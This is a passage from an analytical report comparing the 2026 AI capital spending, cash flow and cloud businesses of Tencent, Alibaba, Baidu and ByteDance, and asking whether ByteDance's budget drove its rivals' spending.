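Xiaowei, an assistant inside WeChat, is the most ambitious of these products. It has 30 million daily users, and Tencent wants to offer it to all 1.4 billion WeChat users, according to 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026). Managers said that even at that scale it would cost less per quarter than the chatbot Yuanbao did earlier in the year, because it uses a specialised model that is cheap to run. They hope it will add 10% or 20% to the several hundred billion yuan that WeChat's businesses bring in each year.

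Tencent's new AI products are losing a lot of money for now. Its adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was 68.1 billion yuan, and would have been 83.3 billion without them. The 15.2 billion difference is about three times what it was a year earlier. If WeChat's businesses took in 300 billion yuan a year (a hypothetical figure), a 10% gain would add 30 billion, about half of what the AI products now cost Tencent annually.

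Tencent's cash position has changed even faster than its profit. Free cash flow in the third quarter was negative 69.1 billion yuan. *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？* (李, 2026) breaks down this figure. The first two rows below are derived from Tencent's statement that free cash flow would have been positive 16.9 billion yuan without advance payments for computing.

| Tencent, July to September 2026 | Billion yuan |
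|---|---|
| Cash from operations, before advance payments for computing | 88.6 |
| Advance payments for computing | −86.0 |
| Cash from operations, as published | 2.6 |
| Payments for capital assets | −65.1 |
| Payments for media content | −4.6 |
| Lease payments | −2.0 |
| Free cash flow | −69.1 |

The advance payments were larger than the payments for capital assets. Together they came to 151 billion yuan in three months, about as much as ByteDance reportedly spent in all of 2025. At the end of September, Tencent's debt exceeded its cash and similar holdings by 13.7 billion yuan, whereas a year earlier it had held 102.4 billion yuan more than it owed.

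Tencent can sustain this for some time. Its adjusted quarterly profit of 66.5 billion yuan (about $9.9 billion) is almost equal to ByteDance's quarterly average for the first half of the year. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, expects advance payments to fall now that the company has signed long-term contracts, and some of that money may come back. According to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*, he expects cash capital spending to stay near its peak for the rest of 2026 and through 2027, then probably decline. If payments for capital assets stayed at their third-quarter level, they would total about 260 billion yuan in 2027.

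Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects the company's finances to improve markedly in 2028. He argues that Tencent will have the data centres it needs by then, and that any further equipment will be much cheaper. But depreciation, which is charged against profit, will still be rising. Depreciation on property and equipment was 12 billion yuan in the third quarter, up 64% from a year earlier, while capital spending had risen more than sixfold. If the equipment bought in that quarter lasts five years, it alone will add about 4 billion yuan to each quarter's depreciation.

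### Alibaba: computing to sell

Alibaba's capital expenditure rose 75% from a year earlier to 67.7 billion yuan in the June quarter, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026). In the September quarter it was 50.5 billion yuan, up 60% from 31.5 billion a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). That was about 25% less than in the June quarter.

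Alibaba said its capital spending varies partly because of the timing of its purchases, so the decline does not show that the company wanted to spend less.

Alibaba can earn the money back more directly than Tencent because renting out computing is one of its main businesses. Its AI cloud and computing division took in 61 billion yuan in the September quarter, up 53%, and revenue from outside customers grew 64%, 饶 reports. The division made an adjusted profit of 8.8 billion yuan, a margin of 14.5%.

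Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects AI computing to pay for itself within three years. If he is right and the equipment lasts five years, Alibaba will have two years of returns after recovering its money. Wu also kept a target of more than $100 billion in yearly cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030. The cloud division's total sales, including those to other parts of Alibaba, now run at about $36 billion a year, so it would have to grow by at least 29% a year for four years to reach the target. Wu expects growth of 30% to 45% in 2027, which would keep it on course.

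Alibaba also spends heavily on its own AI products. One unit develops its models, the Qwen chatbot and its office agent. In the September quarter, that unit lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion yuan. The loss was three times as large as a year earlier and slightly exceeded the cloud division's profit.

Alibaba's cash from operations fell about 45 billion yuan short of its capital spending in the June quarter, and its free cash flow was minus 34.5 billion yuan in the September quarter. In August it raised HK$80 billion (nearly 70 billion yuan) by selling new shares, enough to cover most of the two shortfalls. It earmarked all of the proceeds for AI, mainly infrastructure.

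In November, Wu said Alibaba might lower its long-term computing target and its overall investment plan because governments were changing their rules on computing power. The target was 20 gigawatts of data centres, about four times what ByteDance is thought to occupy in China. He still expected investment to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and did not expect positive cash flow until the second half of 2028.

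Alibaba promised to spend more than 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. If that period began in April 2025, Alibaba had spent about 244 billion by the halfway point, counting all its capital spending. To stop at 380 billion, it would have to cut spending to about 23 billion a quarter, less than half what it spent in the latest quarter, at the time when Wu expects investment to be heaviest. Alibaba will almost certainly spend well over 380 billion, even if it lowers its longer-term plans.

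### Baidu: its own chips and a smaller cloud

Baidu's spending is much smaller but has grown about as fast. Baidu (2026) reported 5.9 billion yuan of capital spending for the first quarter, and in August the company reported 11.4 billion for the second. It spent 7.3 billion in the third quarter, excluding its video service iQIYI, according to 凤凰网. The nine-month total of 24.6 billion is twice what Baidu spent in all of 2025.

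Baidu's advertising business is shrinking while the company spends on AI. Advertising revenue fell 22% in the third quarter to 11.9 billion yuan. Revenue from AI cloud infrastructure rose 94% to 8.2 billion yuan, according to 凤凰网科技's *百度第三季度营收308.1亿元 核心AI新业务收入132亿元* (2026), which made up for the lost sales but not the lost profit. Advertising needs few new machines, whereas renting out more computing requires more chips and electricity. Baidu's gross margin excluding iQIYI fell from 47.3% to 39.4% in a year.

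Baidu's cloud growth has also been uneven. Infrastructure revenue fell from 8.8 billion yuan in the first quarter to 7.3 billion in the second, then recovered in the third. It totaled 24.3 billion over the nine months, nearly equal to Baidu's capital spending in the same period. GPU Cloud, the part that rents out AI processors, grew faster, at 191% in the third quarter.

Baidu's own line of AI chips, Kunlun, sets it apart from Tencent. Baidu runs its Ernie models on the current chip, the P800, and expects the next one, the M100, to be ready for mass production by the end of 2026, according to 东方财富网's *百度第三季度GPU云收入增长191%，昆仑芯M100预计年底前具备量产条件* (2026). It plans to start selling access in 2027 to a "supernode", which links 1,024 chips so they can work together on one large job. Baidu does not report separate revenue or production figures for Kunlun in its results, so outsiders cannot tell how much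 of its cloud runs on these chips.

Like Baidu, Alibaba is developing its own AI chips. Its chip unit, T-Head, plans to release a new AI processor, the Zhenwu V900, and a supernode built from it in the first quarter of 2027, Yicai reports. Baidu's chips therefore give it some protection from shortages but no clear advantage over the market leader.

Baidu is the most cautious of the three companies. In November its managers said customer demand and the time needed to recover the money would limit new spending, and that Baidu would not blindly chase ever larger general models, according to DoNews' *百度：资本支出将严格聚焦于AI能力，AI云收入增速将保持在80%以上*. Much of this year's growth came from making better use of computing power Baidu already had. The managers plan to invest faster in 2027 and expect cloud infrastructure revenue to keep growing by more than 80% for the next few quarters.

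Longer contracts make this less risky. Baidu's three largest GPU Cloud customers all signed multi-year renewals in 2026, and one new contract is six times as long as the old one, according to a sponsored article on Caixin's website. The article promotes Baidu, but the examples come from the company's earnings call.

Baidu has been cautious, and some investors worry that its models have fallen behind those of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Its Hong Kong shares closed on 17 November at their lowest in five years. Baidu could afford to spend more. Its bank loans doubled to about 51 billion yuan between December and September, but it still held 276.6 billion in cash and investments.

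### The four companies by calendar year

The table marks each figure as spent (published by the company), guided (based on what managers told investors), reported (from unnamed sources) or estimated. The full-year estimates for 2026 assume each rival spends as much from October to December as in the third quarter.

| Billion yuan | Alibaba | Tencent | Baidu | ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 126, spent (year to March 2026) | 79.2, spent | 12.1, spent | about 150, reported |
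| January to March 2026 | about 28, estimated | 31.9, spent | 5.9, spent | unknown |
| April to June 2026 | 67.7, spent | 52.8, spent | 11.4, spent | unknown |
| July to September 2026 | 50.5, spent | 81.4, spent | 7.3, spent | unknown |
| First nine months of 2026 | about 146, partly estimated | 166.2, spent | 24.6, spent | unknown |
| All of 2026 | about 197, estimated | about 248, estimated | about 32, estimated | over 200 or 400–500, both reported |
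| 2027 | heaviest period begins, guided | about 260 in payments, guided | faster new investment, guided | 680, reported as under discussion |

ByteDance's rank depends on which leaked budget is right. With just over 200 billion yuan, it would spend about as much as Alibaba and less than Tencent. With $70 billion, or 476 billion yuan, it would spend nearly twice as much as Tencent and about as much as the estimates for all three rivals combined.

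In June, Goldman Sachs forecast that the four companies would spend about $100 billion in total. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are on course to spend about $70 billion, which would leave about $30 billion for ByteDance. The forecast therefore now fits ByteDance's smaller budget better, though Goldman may have expected a different split.

### What spoils the comparison

Alibaba's financial year ends in March, so the 126 billion yuan includes the first three months of 2026 and excludes the same months of 2025. Alibaba spent about 39 billion in the June quarter of 2025 and 31.5 billion in the September quarter, which leaves about 56 billion for the following two quarters. The table counts half of that in January to March 2026. If the true split was very uneven, Alibaba's nine-month total could be off by 10 billion yuan or more.

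Tencent recorded 81.4 billion yuan of capital spending in the third quarter but paid only 65.1 billion, since a company can record a server when it arrives and pay for it later. Baidu's figures come from its cash flow statement and show money paid. Alibaba's figure is probably close to money paid as well, because its capital spending accounts for nearly all of the gap between its operating cash and its free cash flow. If all three counted only payments, Tencent would still be the largest spender that quarter, but its lead over Alibaba would shrink from 31 billion yuan to about 15 billion.

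Tencent records its 86 billion yuan in advance payments under operating cash flow, not capital spending. Some of that money may become capital spending when equipment arrives, but any that prepays for rented computing may never be counted that way. Tencent's capital spending therefore understates how much cash it committed to AI in 2026.

Yicai Global treats "cash capex" and "prepayments" as the same thing, but Li's breakdown separates them. Mitchell's two forecasts are therefore compatible, because advance payments can fall while payments for capital assets stay near their peak.

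Alibaba said that advance payments from its cloud customers had offset part of its higher spending. Tencent's cash position was weaker because its suppliers demanded advance payment.

The value of the assets Baidu leases rose from 9.3 billion to 25.3 billion yuan between January and September. Baidu did not explain what it was leasing. If the increase is for data centres and servers, adding it to capital spending would raise Baidu's nine-month total by 65%. ByteDance also rents data centres, which makes its total spending similarly uncertain.

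Tencent and Baidu also calculate free cash flow differently. Both subtract capital spending, but Tencent subtracts lease payments and the cost of media content as well. Tencent's shortfall would have been 6.6 billion yuan smaller under Baidu's method.

The most serious flaw in the May comparison is that it sets ByteDance's plan against Tencent's result of 79.2 billion yuan, which suggests that ByteDance was about to spend five or six times as much as Tencent. Based on the estimates in the table, ByteDance will spend between 0.8 and 2 times as much in 2026.

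### Did ByteDance push its rivals to spend?

The timing suggests that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were not simply reacting to ByteDance's plan. All three increased their spending sharply between April and June, but Bloomberg didn't report the plan until 27 May. Large companies order servers months ahead, so they must have decided on most of that quarter's spending before the report appeared. From July to September, when a reaction should have begun to show, Alibaba's spending fell by a quarter and Baidu's by more than a third, while Tencent's rose.

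The companies also give reasons unrelated to ByteDance's budget. Alibaba cites customer demand, more expensive chip components and the extra processors that agents need. Tencent cites training its models, running WorkBuddy and serving cloud customers. These explanations are self-serving, because chief executives don't want to tell shareholders that they are spending 80 billion yuan a quarter in case a competitor does the same. But customer demand for AI computing and higher equipment prices explain the timing better than ByteDance's budget does, since the American hyperscalers also raised their budgets in 2026 and were hardly responding to ByteDance.

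Lau's own forecast is the best evidence that competition still influences Tencent's spending. He expects the equipment Tencent is buying in 2026 and 2027 to be much cheaper in 2028, and the same machines to do more work each year as software improves. Tencent could save money by waiting, but it is buying near peak prices, presumably because it fears that users and business customers will settle on another company's AI in the meantime. ByteDance is the most obvious competitor for it to fear, given Doubao's lead over Yuanbao.

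ByteDance's plan may also have affected its rivals through the supply of chips. If ByteDance was asking suppliers for tens of billions of dollars' worth of processors in the spring, the suppliers could have told Tencent that it needed to pay early to secure its chips. Tencent made unusually large advance payments in the second and third quarters, when ByteDance was considering its larger budget. No source documents such a conversation, and a general shortage would also have led Tencent to pay early. The shortage could benefit Baidu, since ByteDance has reportedly discussed buying chips from it.

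Most of the increase therefore looks like a response to the demand and chip shortage that all the companies face. ByteDance probably added to the pressure, especially on Tencent, but more through Doubao's success and ByteDance's chip orders than through news reports of its spending. The November export rule makes the competition for chips harder to stop, because all four companies now need more Chinese-made chips.
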